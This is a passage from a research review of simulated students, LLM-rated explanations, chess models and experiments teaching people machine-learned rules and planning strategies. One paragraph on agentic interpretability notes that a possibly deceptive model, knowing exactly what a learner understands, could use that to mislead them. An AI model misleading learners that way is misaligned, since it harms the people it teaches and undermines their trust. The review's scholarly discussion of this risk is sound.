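The paper reports no experiments, but its scale shows how much a developer is claiming. Raphael, a simulated child, has an E3 misconception, and his profile doesn't allow him to learn. If he understood a good explanation and remembered it, that would count as a failure. This may suit teachers who want to practise asking questions, but it means the study tests whether a model can stay the same, which is nearly the opposite of what we need to predict teachability.

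A simulation can sound like a student, make a student's errors, or improve as a student does after a lesson. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others, and researchers have tested the first two far more than the third.

The strongest evidence that simulated students resemble real ones comes from *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026), which limits what the language model controls. It simulates students who write short Python programs about physics. A statistical model, fitted to nine recorded sessions with real students, controls when and for how long the simulated student plans, writes code or looks for errors. A separate record gives the probability that the student has mastered each skill and blocks some concepts completely. One call to the language model then makes a plan, which may be wrong, and another writes the code. The second call is instructed to follow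 the plan rather than diagnose the problem, because otherwise the model tends to correct any mistake silently.

Seventy-one people watched animated recordings of real and simulated students at work and judged whether each one was real. They were right 52.8% of the time, which is about chance. They recognised 62% of the real recordings but only 43% of the simulated ones, partly because they tended to call everything real. Much of the likeness seems to come from the nine recorded sessions. Without the part of the simulation fitted to those sessions, the simulated students' mix of activities was far less like that of real students.

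BEAGLE also repeated the same type of error in 86% of its runs, compared with 8% for a model told only to act like a novice. Wang and colleagues consider this realistic because it lies between the prompted model's rate and the 92% of an older, rule-based program. Neither of those is a human rate, so the comparison shows that BEAGLE repeats errors more often than the prompted model, but not that it repeats them as often as a student. Its response to teaching is partly fixed in advance, since it can recover a blocked concept only after a tutor gives a hint about that concept. A simulation built this way therefore can't show whether such a hint would help a real student.

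Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CogEvolution*, came closest to testing improvement. They used records of 1,245 eighth-graders over six months of mathematics practice. Their simulated student keeps an explicit summary of its knowledge, K, and updates it after each exercise:

new K = old K + ω × (best new idea − old K)

When an exercise conflicts with what the simulated student knows, a language model proposes several new ideas, and the program picks one that explains the exercise and isn't too far from the student's current knowledge. The student then moves a fraction ω of the way towards that idea, where ω depends on how deeply the student engages with the exercise. If ω is 0.2, the student moves a fifth of the way.

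About 77% of this system's errors matched typical student misconceptions, compared with 42% to 58% for prompted language models. Its error rate also fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as the students' did. Zhang and colleagues report that its learning curve had a fit of 0.92, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.45 to 0.61 for the prompted models.

The article defines the fit in one place as how well a standard learning curve describes the simulated student, and in another as how closely the simulated error rates match the human ones, which makes it hard to interpret. Even under the second definition, a simulated class can score high while improving less than the real one. If the simulated curve has the right average and shape but only a fraction b of the students' improvement, its fit is 1 − (1 − b)². A simulated class that improved 72% as much as the real one could therefore score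 0.92, and one that improved a quarter as much could score 0.44.

Matching an average learning curve is also easier than predicting the effect of a lesson, since almost any program that learns quickly and then slows down will roughly fit the curve. MacLellan's fraction model, which used no language model, passed a more relevant test by predicting which of two practice schedules would produce better later scores. None of these four studies taught two different lessons to both simulated and real students to see whether the same lesson worked better for both groups.

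### Simulated readers of explanations

A language model can also simulate someone who reads an explanation and then answers questions. If it learned more from the explanations that help people most, researchers could use it to narrow down a long list of candidates before running an experiment, even if it didn't act like any particular student.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tried this with 14 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. It adapted five earlier studies of people, one of which was about learning. That study, *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), asked 127 people to judge whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants saw the person's sex and weight, how much the person had drunk and over how long, and whether their stomach was full. Everyone practised on 40 cases and saw the correct answer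 after each, together with one of three messages. They then judged 40 new cases without feedback.

| Type of message | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | With 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit | 63.6% |
| Causal explanation | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% |
| No explanation | John is over the limit | 59.0% |

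These percentages are averages over practice and test, although Kenny and colleagues treat them as scores on new cases. They also differ very little. Only the gap between counterfactual explanations and no explanation is statistically significant, and the two smaller gaps are each about 1.2 or 1.3 times their standard error. Even if the three averages were exactly right, the groups would come out in the same order in only about four out of five experiments of this size. The explanation also had little effect on what people gained from practice. Between practice and test, they got better at using sex and stomach fullness, which have only two values each, but not at using weight, time or amount drunk.

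The models did a different task from the people, because the models' training data may have included the formula for estimating blood alcohol. Kenny and colleagues invented a rule that uses five unnamed features, gave each model five solved examples, and asked it 300 new questions under each of the three conditions. The conditions ranked in the same order for eight of the 14 models as for people, and in nearly the same order for five more. There are six possible orders, so about two models would have matched by chance if their orders had been random and independent. The models weren't fully independent, since all were given the same examples and several came from the same company, but the agreement is probably not due to chance.

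However, the experiment may mainly show that more information helps both people and models. In the counterfactual condition, models saw each of the five examples again with a change that reversed the answer, so they had ten solved examples instead of five. People in the original study also got extra information from counterfactuals, but they had 40 cases to learn from, so it made up a smaller share of what they saw.

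Kenny and colleagues explain why a model could rank explanations correctly even if its scores are nothing like a person's. Call the difference between the model's score and the human score the model's error. For any two explanations, the order is sure to stay the same as long as

difference between the model's two errors < difference between the two human scores

Suppose a model scores 75%, 72% and 70% under the three conditions. Each score is about 11 points too high, so the order is still right. If the model scored 76% instead of 72% with causal explanations, its error there would rise from 10.6 to 14.6 points, and it would wrongly rank them first. When human scores are only two points apart, the model's errors have to be almost equal for it to rank the conditions correctly. In 26 comparisons from four of the studies, models tended to agree with people more often when the human difference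 was larger. They are therefore better at identifying a very bad explanation than at choosing between two good ones.

The models may well have been trained on the original studies. Warren and colleagues published their results years before most of the models came out. This matters less for this task than for some of the others, because a model had to answer new questions correctly, and the finding that counterfactuals had helped people wouldn't supply the answers. In the tasks that asked for opinions, such as how likely someone was to watch a recommended film, a model could score well just by reproducing people's published preferences among the explanations.

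Kenny and colleagues checked for this by asking one model, GPT-4o, to recall the published ratings from the film study. Its answers had a correlation of only 0.21 with the real ratings. The check didn't cover the blood-alcohol results or the newer models. Kenny and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could be influenced by a result it fails to recall on request.

The models' competence was also a problem in one of the other tasks, which was to work out people's professions from short biographies. The models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference, so Kenny and colleagues left this task out of their main results. They recommend using models alongside experiments with people rather than in place of them.

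### Reading an explanation and training on it

In the blood-alcohol adaptation, the examples and explanations remained available to the model while it answered, whereas a person taking a transfer test has to remember them. Training a network on explanations and then testing it without them is closer to a transfer test and can lead to different conclusions.

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two approaches. They had three language models answer questions about short passages and collected several types of explanation for each answer. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then tried to predict how each would answer a different question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The table shows how much the explanations increased the share of exactly correct predictions, in percentage points.

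| Explanation of the first answer | Improvement across the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| That sentence plus its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
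| The most influential single word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Fluent writing added little, and a plain template that quoted the key sentence was much more useful than polished prose. Like the 2025 circuit study, this result is a reason not to judge explanations by how well they read.

Hong and Roth then trained a smaller network to imitate each model's answers, with or without explanations in the training material, and tested it without explanations. Only training on step-by-step reasoning consistently improved its answers. For the templates that quoted words or sentences, the gains from training on explanations correlated weakly or even negatively with the gains from reading them. Apparently, an explanation can help a student while it is in view but not improve the answers the student later gives alone.

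These correlations are rough, since each covers only three models and two ways of scoring. No human readers were tested, so it's unclear whether people's results would look more like the gains from reading or the gains from training. The networks were also learning to predict another model's answers, including its mistakes, rather than to find correct answers. When GPT-5-mini read one model's step-by-step reasoning and had to predict a different model's answers, it kept most of the benefit, probably because the reasoning also contained useful information about the passage.

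Training a stand-in student on the material, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero checkpoints, is probably a more informative way to choose what to teach than asking a language model to read and rate the material. But the stand-in may learn in ways that a person doesn't.

### Networks trained on human games

Researchers can make the student more human in chess, because websites have records of huge numbers of games between players of known strength. The Maia project trains networks to predict the move a person will play instead of the best move. The original Maia used a separate network for each range of ratings, and Maia-2 combined them into one. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of human moves correctly, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 on the same 884,049 positions. No model could reach 100%, since two equally strong players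 often choose different moves in the same position.

Maia-3 receives the ratings of both players along with the current position and the seven before it. It represents a player rated r as a mixture of two lists of numbers that it learned in training, one for a rating of 0 and one for an engine-like rating of 5000:

player = (1 − r/5000) × weak + (r/5000) × strong

In this model, a player rated 1500 is therefore 70% weak and 30% strong, and one rated 1900 is 62% weak and 38% strong. By changing r, we can ask how the same position would look to players of different strengths. Monroe and colleagues suggest that such models could help with teaching and with tracing how players improve.

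Maia's predictions compare different people at one time and don't follow anyone as they learn. They can identify moves that slightly stronger players find and the student doesn't, which are the obvious candidates for a lesson, but they can't show how hard those moves are to learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maia gives a manoeuvre a probability of 20% for players rated 1500 and 45% for players rated 1900. Someone rated 1500 might be able to learn it in an afternoon, or the stronger players might find it because they calculate more accurately, which took them years of practice. Maia's predictions would be the same in both cases.

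A model of learning would need records of what players studied and how the same players played before and after. Keen players tend to both study and play more, so researchers would have to assign at least some lessons at random to separate the effect of a lesson from the effect of practice. If players who studied the manoeuvre went from 20% to 35% on new positions, and a comparison group went from 20% to 26%, its teachability for those players would be 9 percentage points. Maia can estimate the initial 20%, but there is not yet a model that can predict the 9 points from a player's earlier games and the content of the lesson.

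Models of individual players would help set a simulated learner's starting point. Monroe and colleagues report that McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify players from a few of their games, and predicted a person's moves better after fine-tuning a network on that person's games. A 2025 system, Maia4All, needs far fewer games because it starts from typical players and adjusts from there. Researchers could also use such a model to help measure learning, by fitting it to someone's games before a lesson and checking whether the person later departs from its predictions in the positions the lesson covered. But a model's close match to someone's current habits is not evidence about how easily that person can change them.

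Maia could also be the stand-in student in Schut and colleagues' method. It would start with more human habits than an AlphaZero checkpoint, so it might reveal concepts that are hard to learn because they conflict with those habits. But it would still learn as a neural network does. To find out whether this matters, researchers would have to teach several concepts to both Maia and people and compare which ones each learned best.

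Grandmasters would be especially hard to imitate. Maia-3 learned from blitz games, in which players have only a few minutes for all their moves, while a grandmaster studying AlphaZero's puzzles can think for much longer. Maia can show a player rated 1500 what people rated 1900 do differently, but the strongest human players are rated around 3000. Although the formula accepts higher ratings, no human games show how a person rated 3300 would play, and machine-unique knowledge is almost by definition missing from the records.

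### A model that studies its learner

A model could assess what a person can learn while teaching them, instead of predicting it in advance. This is the idea behind agentic interpretability, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025. Over a conversation of many turns, the model estimates what the person knows and uses that estimate to choose what to explain next. The person comes to better understand the model, and perhaps ideas that only the model has. Most other research on explaining models examines their inner workings without the model taking part.

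The approach resembles the adaptive teaching programs that Johns and Rafferty and their colleagues built, but those programs can only choose among examples or questions a researcher has prepared. A language model can write a new example in reply to a confused question, and the learner can tell it what went wrong. But what the model has inferred about the learner may exist only in its activations and in the conversation, where it is difficult to check.

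One way to check whether a model adapts to a learner would be to have it predict the learner's answers to the quizzes and concept tests that Kim and colleagues suggest. If its predictions were no better than those for an average learner, it wouldn't really be adapting to the person, however personal its explanations sounded. The leakage results give some reason to doubt that models adapt, since they show how easily a model loses track of what a child is not supposed to know. But a model could be bad at playing a child and still be good at teaching one.

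Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to evaluate. The person's replies are part of the method, so no two learners get exactly the same lesson. An experiment with a control group that learns without the teacher could still measure how well the teacher works overall, but it wouldn't show which explanations helped. Simulated learners could make such experiments much cheaper, but only if they respond to teaching as people do.

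Kim and colleagues also point out the limitation that a conversation trades some completeness for interactivity and relies on the model to cooperate. They therefore consider the proposal less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that might be deceptive. A model with exact information about what someone understands can use it to teach them well, but also to mislead them. In chess, a player can at least test a doubtful idea against another engine.

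## Experiments that teach people rules learned by logic programs

Few experiments that teach people machine-learned knowledge include a comparison group that studies without the machine's help. The main exceptions are four studies by overlapping teams at Imperial College London and the University of Bamberg. In each, a program learned rules from examples, and the researchers compared people who saw the rules, or an explanation of them, with people who saw neither. The effects ranged from a large benefit to clear harm. Experts already knew all these rules, so none was machine-unique knowledge, but the rules were new to most participants or presented in an unfamiliar form.

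### How a program learns a readable rule

The programs use inductive logic programming. A researcher supplies background facts, along with some examples that belong to a concept and some that don't. The program then searches for rules that, combined with the facts, cover all the examples that belong and none of the others.

Suppose the facts are that Jake is Alice's father and Alice is Ted's mother, and that the pair Jake and Ted belongs to the concept to be learned. A possible rule is that X and Y belong if X is the father of some Z and Z is the mother of Y. The program needs four such rules to cover every grandparent, because each of the two links can be a father or a mother. Great-grandparents would take eight, unless the program invents an intermediate concept. Two rules can define a new relation, which the program just labels p1 but a person would call "parent", that holds if X is Y's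 father or mother. A third rule can then define a great-grandparent as three p1 links in a row.

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tested whether such inventions make rules easier to understand. They showed the rules for four family relations to 78 cognitive science students, who all knew some logic programming, and asked them seven questions about each relation. The inventions did not help in general. They may have helped with the great-grandparent relation, where they shorten the rules most, but only under the hardest conditions, and the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

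Recognising the concept seemed to matter more. Students who correctly named the grandparent relation averaged 6.6 out of 7, while those who gave a wrong name averaged 5.0. For "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, the averages were 5.8 and 3.1. But stronger students may have been better at both naming and answering, and asking students to think of a name first did not improve their answers.

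### A rule that people could use but not find

In a second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent relation as invented chemistry and gave the people in the family tree two-letter names. A program called Metagol learned four rules from a few examples. The researchers randomly divided 43 students into two groups. The first group studied the examples, tried to write down the rule and took a seven-question test. This group then saw Metagol's rules and took a second test. The second group did an unrelated task, saw the rules and took only the second test.

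| Group | What they had worked with | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| First, before seeing the rules | Examples | 1.76 |
| First, after seeing the rules | Examples, then rules | 5.24 |
| Second | Rules | 4.33 |

Only one of the 22 students in the first group found the correct rule. The increase from 1.76 to 5.24 is highly significant, but some of it could come from having already taken a similar test. A fairer comparison uses each group's first test, where the students with rules scored 2.57 points higher, or about 3.7 standard errors. These averages leave out the student who found the rule and scored 7. Including that student would raise the self-learning average to 2.0 and reduce the gap to 2.3 points.

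This was the first experimental evidence that a machine had reached Michie's ultra-strong grade, but the conditions were favourable. The students could already read the language Metagol writes its rules in. In the experiment on family relations, the rules also stayed on the screen beside the questions. If they did here too, the students had to follow a rule rather than remember it, which is easier than a normal transfer test. The later studies translated the rules into ordinary language and taught people who had not been trained to read Metagol's.

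### When an explanation makes people worse

Ai and colleagues first tried to teach ordinary noughts and crosses to London undergraduates, German middle-school pupils and online workers. Explanations had no consistent effect in any group. The adults mostly knew the game already, and the pupils seemed overwhelmed, so the 2020 study used a disguised version, the Island Game.

Participants chose a move in 15 positions before the lesson and 15 after it. In each set, five positions could be won in one move, five in two and five in three. During the lesson, they chose between two moves in each of nine positions and then learned which was right. The taught group also saw pictures and short texts based on the program's rules, such as an explanation that the right move created two pairs and left the opponent with none, while the wrong move created too few pairs.

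Ninety online workers took part. The main analysis covered 58 of them, 29 in each group, whose scores before the lesson were close to average. The taught group did better than the self-learning group on two-move wins (p = 0.028), but the groups did not differ significantly on one-move wins. The taught group's scores on three-move wins fell after the explanations (p = 0.005), and Ai and colleagues conclude that these people did significantly worse than they would have without help.

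The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. If we correct for testing three types of position, the p-value for harm rises to 0.015, which is still significant, but the p-value for benefit rises to 0.084.

Ai and colleagues attribute the harm to people learning only part of the rule. To win in three moves, a player first makes one pair, which forces the opponent to block, and then makes two pairs at once. Someone who remembers only "make a pair" will find several moves that fit but don't lead to a win. A player who never saw the rule might look ahead instead. If this account is right, the taught group's mistakes on these positions should often be moves that create exactly one pair. Researchers could check this against the recorded moves.

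### Learning to merge before learning to sort

A long rule might do less harm if people learned it in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) explored this idea in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, using merge sort, an efficient sorting method. It starts with single items and repeatedly merges pairs of ordered rows into longer ones. Merging is quick because the lightest remaining item is always at the front of one of the two rows.

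Participants arranged fruit by weight, using a balance scale to compare two pieces at a time. Some learned merging before sorting, and others learned sorting first. About half of each group also saw explanations of merging, based on rules that Metagol's successor had learned, but no one saw explanations of sorting. Everyone finished with a sorting test, scored by how closely their arrangement matched the correct order.

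The researchers recruited 124 online workers and analysed the 79 whose results on a short reasoning test were close to average, about 20 in each of the four groups. Those who learned to merge before learning to sort were significantly better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting, and they did not change the effect of the order.

Ai and colleagues had predicted that learning to merge first would help people learn to sort, because it reduces the number of rules they might have to consider. In their program, someone who can already merge needs three more clauses to sort, built from eight available concepts, which gives a rough count of 8³ = 512 possibilities. Someone who can't merge needs five clauses built from six concepts, which gives 6⁵ = 7,776. The argument resembles Goldman and Kearns's suggestion of teaching a neighbouring concept first.

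A simpler explanation, though, is that people who learned to merge first practised sorting just before the sorting test, while the others had a merging lesson and a merging test in between. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such timing effects are hard to rule out. They could reduce the problem by giving every group the same delay between sorting practice and the final test.

The researchers also looked for signs that people had rediscovered known algorithms, by comparing the order in which each person weighed the fruit with the orders used by 24 sorting programs. Of the 20 people who learned to merge first without explanations, two used something like merge sort at least once during practice, and nine did in the test. People given explanations moved towards quick sort, which also divides the problem into smaller ones, and the number who used it at least once rose from seven to 13 of 20.

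These counts exaggerate the change, because there were four practice problems and eight test problems. Someone who used quick sort on 17.5% of problems, the group's average in practice, would have a 54% chance of using it at least once in four problems and a 79% chance in eight. The extra problems could therefore account for most of the increase in quick sort. They explain less of the increase in merge sort, since they would only raise the number of people using it from about two to about four. However, Ai and colleagues highlighted the algorithm that had increased most in each group, and the attempts that resembled merge sort did not score significantly better than that group's other attempts.

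### Finding faults in circuits

In their circuit study, released in 2025 and revised in 2026, Ai and colleagues taught people how to choose an informative test. Participants saw a network of gates that carried power from batteries to a light bulb. One gate was broken, and to find it they could connect extra power at a point they chose. If the bulb lit up, the fault was before that point; otherwise it was elsewhere. The best test divides the suspect gates as evenly as possible.

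Ai and colleagues scored each choice by how much information it would provide. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit, three and five provides 0.95, and one and seven provides 0.54. A nearly even split scores almost as well as an even one, so it is hard to detect improvement in people who already choose sensible tests.

The revised study recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. All of them worked through three short lessons on circuits with feedback. Of the 144, 40 received no explanation, 62 read explanations from a pipeline of language models, and 42 read explanations written by experts. In the pipeline, two models trained on computer code each described the learned rules in plain English, and a third model combined their descriptions.

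Neither type of explanation significantly changed performance on circuits, water pipes or ordered lists. The first version of the study, which analyzed data from 83 participants, had found the same for the pipeline's explanations. People in that version did much better than random guessing, so they either found the task easy or learned it from the lessons alone.

The null result does not rule out a moderate effect. With 40 people in one group and 62 in the other, a true benefit of 0.4 standard deviations would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time.

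Ai and colleagues then divided participants into 56 who did well on the first trial and 88 who did not. Among the 56, those who read the expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher (d ≈ 1) than those who had studied alone. Those who read the pipeline's explanations showed no such benefit. This analysis was exploratory, so the result needs testing in another experiment before it can be relied on.

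For the lesson on choosing a test, the experts wrote 38 words telling people to note the sizes of the two groups each test would create and choose the test whose smaller group is largest. The pipeline used more than 300 words for the same idea. It introduced four imaginary tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", then explained how to use each one and why the method works. Someone who already half understood the problem could probably use the short version at once, but might have to search the long one for the instruction they needed.

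### High ratings and no benefit

In an earlier round of tests, three language models rated hundreds of candidate texts from 1 to 10, based on qualities such as accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. They gave the pipeline's texts higher ratings than those a single model wrote without help from the code models. The researchers then checked the top quarter by hand and chose one text for each lesson.

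The judges used the experts' texts as reference answers and gave them no competing scores, so they did not rate the pipeline above the experts. The pipeline's high ratings also did not guarantee that its texts would help people. The ratings may even have favoured the wrong texts, since a 38-word instruction has little room for depth, creativity or detail.

The judges also preferred the pipeline's explanations of the Island Game to the fixed templates from the 2020 study, which they said lacked context and depth. Yet people had improved at two-move wins with templates of this kind. The pipeline's texts might teach the game even better, but nobody has tested them on players.

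The judges could also miss serious mistakes. One candidate text told people to count the gates before and after each test point. The judges scored it 8, 6 and 9, although this method gives the wrong answer in many branching circuits. Ai and colleagues caught this error, but a text that they did use seems to contain another. The program's rule groups the gates whose output all flows through the test point, while the pipeline's text for the second lesson groups the gates that receive power only from that point. Both descriptions split a simple chain of gates the same way, but they may split a branching circuit differently. The pipeline's explanations may therefore have failed because of errors as well as length.

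The ratings may still be useful. People studied only texts that the judges had rated highly or used as a reference, so it's unknown whether low-rated texts would have taught them less. To find out, researchers would have to teach different groups with texts from across the range of scores and compare the ratings with the gains. Until then, a developer who uses such ratings to choose among thousands of explanations may pick the ones that look most thorough, whether or not they help.

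### Does the cognitive window predict the results?

The four studies can be used to test the cognitive window, the idea that a rule does harm if it is too long and doesn't help if it saves no effort. The table applies both conditions to all the rules, using the Island Game study's limits of two clauses for online workers and four for students.

| Rule taught | Clauses | Prediction from the window | Result |
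|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised grandparent (students) | 4 | Not too long, but no benefit | Large benefit |
| Island Game, one move | 1 | No benefit | No significant effect |
| Island Game, two moves | 2 | Benefit possible | Benefit |
| Island Game, three moves | 7 | Harm | Harm |
| Merging | 3 | Harm, and certainly no benefit | No significant effect |
| Circuit tests | At least 5 | Harm | No significant effect overall |

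The window fits the Island Game, the source of its clause limits, but does poorly elsewhere. The chemistry rules produced the largest benefit of all, but the window predicts none because it compares a rule with a solution that uses as few basic concepts as possible. The chemistry rules use only the two basic relations and need both, so they count as the basic solution themselves. Ai and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict that explanations of merging would not help.

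We could keep the second condition by applying it only when people can find the basic solution on their own. People can do this for one-move wins, but only one student in 22 worked out the chemistry rule. This version is more plausible, but the window does not include the information needed to apply it. Researchers would have to test a small group without the explanation before predicting whether it will help.

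The merging prediction is the best example of a prediction made in advance, because Ai and colleagues derived it from a limit they had already proposed. It was also easy to confirm, because with about 40 people in each group, a benefit would have to be around 0.6 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. The clause limit fits the results less well. Three clauses should have been too many for online workers, yet their merging scores barely changed. However, most of these participants had a college degree, so the students' limit of four clauses might suit them better.

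The limits are probably too low. They are based on written answers about moves, and Ai and colleagues mostly chose moves that people had got wrong or hesitated over. People may also use ideas that they can't put into words. Online workers who had seen the explanations described the two-move strategy well in only two of 37 answers, even though the explanations had improved play on those positions.

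Ai and colleagues used the window to explain the circuit results only after seeing them, and suggested that the explanations were too complex for such a simple task. The formula for the clause limit does not strictly apply, because the circuit program uses a more powerful kind of rule. The lessons also spread the program's five parts over three stages, and each stage might be short enough to fall within the limit.

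The experts and the pipeline explained the same learned program, and both limits depend on that program, so the window gives the same prediction for a 38-word text as for a 300-word one. If the difference among strong starters is real, the wording of an explanation can determine whether it helps, and a calculation based only on the rule can't predict that.

So far, researchers have mostly used the window to describe results after the fact. Its most useful idea is that people may do worse with half of a good rule than with none, and the Island Game supports this. To help researchers choose what to teach, the window would also have to account for how the explanation is written.

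### What a split can show about learners

The circuit study is the only one of the four that compared stronger and weaker learners in any detail. The Island Game and merging studies restricted their main analyses to people with average scores. This reduced noise but also removed most of the people whose results could have shown whether ability matters. The Island Game study included students as a separate group, but only nine entered the main comparison, two of them in the self-learning group.

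The circuit study used a single trial to identify strong starters. Some people must have guessed well, and others must have made a careless mistake on a problem they understood. In the first version of the study, the trials came after the lessons. If the first trial in the revised version also came after them, the explanation could have produced a good answer, and grouping people by that answer would partly separate those the lesson had helped from those it had not. A benefit among "strong starters" would then not show that strong learners benefit more.

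The groups were also small. If the 56 strong starters were spread evenly across the conditions, about 16 read the expert explanations and about 16 studied alone. With groups of that size, the 95% interval for an effect of 1 runs from about 0.3 to 1.7. With two types of explanation, two levels of starting performance and three domains, there are 12 possible comparisons with self-learning. If no explanation had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one would be statistically significant.

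Showing that strong starters benefited more than weak starters requires a direct test of the difference, not just a significant benefit for the strong starters and no significant benefit for the weak ones. If the effect on the weak starters were exactly zero, the two effects would differ by about 2.1 standard errors, which is barely significant even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Likewise, to conclude that the experts' texts were better than the pipeline's, researchers have to compare the two directly, rather than comparing each with self-learning.

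A stronger study would measure ability with several questions before the lesson and use the full range of scores instead of dividing learners into strong and weak. It would also need many more people. With a sample split into equal halves, the difference between the halves' effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so detecting it takes four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size. A two-group experiment needs about 200 people to detect an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and about 800 to test whether the effect differs by that much between strong and weak learners.

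## Experiments that teach strategies and visual cues found by machines

Experts already knew the rules that the logic programs learned. Other researchers have tried to teach people discoveries that were new to them and sometimes looked plainly wrong. Most of these experiments use invented planning games, in which nobody can know a good strategy beforehand. One uses a difference between men's and women's eyes that a neural network could detect but eye doctors could not.

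### Counting the cost of thinking

A chess engine looks for the best move however much calculation it needs, so a person may be unable to use what it finds. Falk Lieder and colleagues search instead for the strategy that gives the best result after subtracting the cost of the thinking it requires. In its simplest form, a strategy's score is

resource-rationality = expected reward − (cost of one planning step × expected number of steps)

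A strategy gets a low score if the thinking it requires outweighs its benefit, so the search rejects it before anyone tries to teach it. Schut and colleagues instead extracted concepts from AlphaZero first and then checked which ones a student could learn.

*Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) used a game in which a monkey climbs a tree. Three branches lead up from the ground, and each splits in two near the top, so there are six routes and 12 stopping places. Each place hides a gain or a loss. Players can pay $1 to click on a place and see its value, and each click represents one act of thinking ahead. They can send the monkey up whenever they like.

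In one version of the game, the possible gains and losses get larger towards the top. The three lowest places are worth between −$4 and $4, the three above them between −$8 and $8, and the top six −$48, −$24, $24 or $48 with equal probability. The averages below follow from these numbers.

| What the player looks at | Average reward | Cost of clicks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
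| The six top places | 43.0 | 6 | 37.0 |
| All 12 places | 45.3 | 12 | 33.3 |

Looking at everything earns the largest reward, because the player can always pick the best route. But the six extra clicks cost $6 and add only about $2.40 to the reward, so this plan has the lower score. Players can do better still by looking at the top places one at a time and stopping when they find a 48. Skirzyński and colleagues' version of this strategy scores 39.17, and the best possible strategy scores 39.97.

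To find the best strategy, a program treats each possible state of the player's knowledge as a position in a game, and each click as a move. It works backwards from the positions where nothing is left to find out, calculating whether one more click is worth the price. Even this small tree has more than 16 million positions.

The researchers choose the price of a click, which covers the effort of gathering information but not the effort of learning or remembering the strategy. Resource-rationality therefore resembles one of the two conditions in Ai and colleagues' cognitive window, that a rule must take little effort to apply. It does not guarantee the other condition, that the rule is simple enough to learn.

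### Turning a strategy into a flowchart

The program's best strategy is a list of what to do in millions of situations. To make it readable, Skirzyński and colleagues recorded 64 examples of the strategy in use and grouped similar decisions. A second program then looked for a short rule that describes the decisions, using 14,206 possible descriptions such as "on the highest level among the places not yet seen". It accepted a rule that earned at least about 70% of the original strategy's reward. If it found no such rule, it dropped the group of decisions that was hardest to describe and tried again. The researchers then translated the rule by hand into a flowchart of yes-or-no questions.

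They tested flowcharts for three versions of the game on people recruited online. One group saw the flowchart while playing ten rounds, and a control group played without it. In the table, d is the difference between the groups' mean scores in standard deviations.

| Where values vary most | People analysed | Clicks that fit the strategy, without and with flowchart (median) | Score, without and with flowchart (median) | d |
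|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the top | 157 | 47%, 74% | 33.25, 36.80 | 0.48 |
| Near the ground | 146 | 45%, 66% | 22.85, 24.45 | 0.16 |
| The same everywhere | 119 | 34%, 54% | 4.00, 6.20 | 0.66 |

The small difference in the second row is not statistically significant. In that version, the best strategy is to look at the nearest places first, which most people do anyway, so the flowchart added little. In the third version, the best strategy is much more complicated, and the flowchart captures only about three quarters of its value. People followed this flowchart least closely but still gained the most relative to the spread of scores, because without it they earned less than half of what was possible. How much a machine's strategy helps seems to depend at least as much on how poor people's intuition is as on how simple the strategy is.

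These results don't show that anyone learned the strategy, because the flowchart was available throughout the test. The two groups also had different incentives, since the researchers paid the flowchart group for following the flowchart and the control group for scoring well. In a fourth experiment, with 440 people, the flowchart group scored a median of 20.10, against 14.25 for people who were told after each round whether their first move had been right. That comparison has the same weakness, because one group could read the strategy while the other had to work it out.

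People can take a long time to discover a strategy on their own. In *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He and Lieder, 2024), 349 people played 120 rounds of a related game without a teacher. The best strategy was to find the one branch that starts with a gain and then pay to look at one of its outermost places. One place on that branch always held +50 and another −50, so seeing one revealed the other. Fewer than 1% of people used this strategy in the first round, and about 29% used it in the last. A lesson that taught it to most people in ten rounds would save a lot of practice, but a comparison group would partly catch up if it practised for long enough.

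### Practising with a tutor

Two later studies removed the help before testing people. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) taught people to plan a flight across a network of airports, again paying to see what each stop was worth. Earlier search programs could handle networks of up to 36 or 180 airports within eight hours, depending on the method. The new approach raised those limits to 540 and 2,520, mainly because it chooses a destination first and then plans the route, as people often do.

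In the first experiment, 168 participants completed ten training rounds and then 15 test rounds without help. The network had ten destinations, and the possible gains and losses got larger towards the end of each route. One group watched the program's strategy click by click. A second group watched a strategy found by an older program for a smaller network. A third received feedback on their own clicks in a very small network, and a fourth practised alone on the full network.

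The first group averaged 204 points per round, compared with 177 for people who practised alone (d = 0.30), and did better than the other two groups. The older teaching methods were no better than practice. But only the first group's tutor used the network that appeared in the test, so the tutors differed in their material as well as their strategies. The evidence is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.006 suggests. With about 40 people per group, an ordinary comparison of averages with d = 0.30 would give a p-value of around 0.17. Consul and colleagues used rank-based tests, which can be more sensitive when scores are very uneven, as these were.

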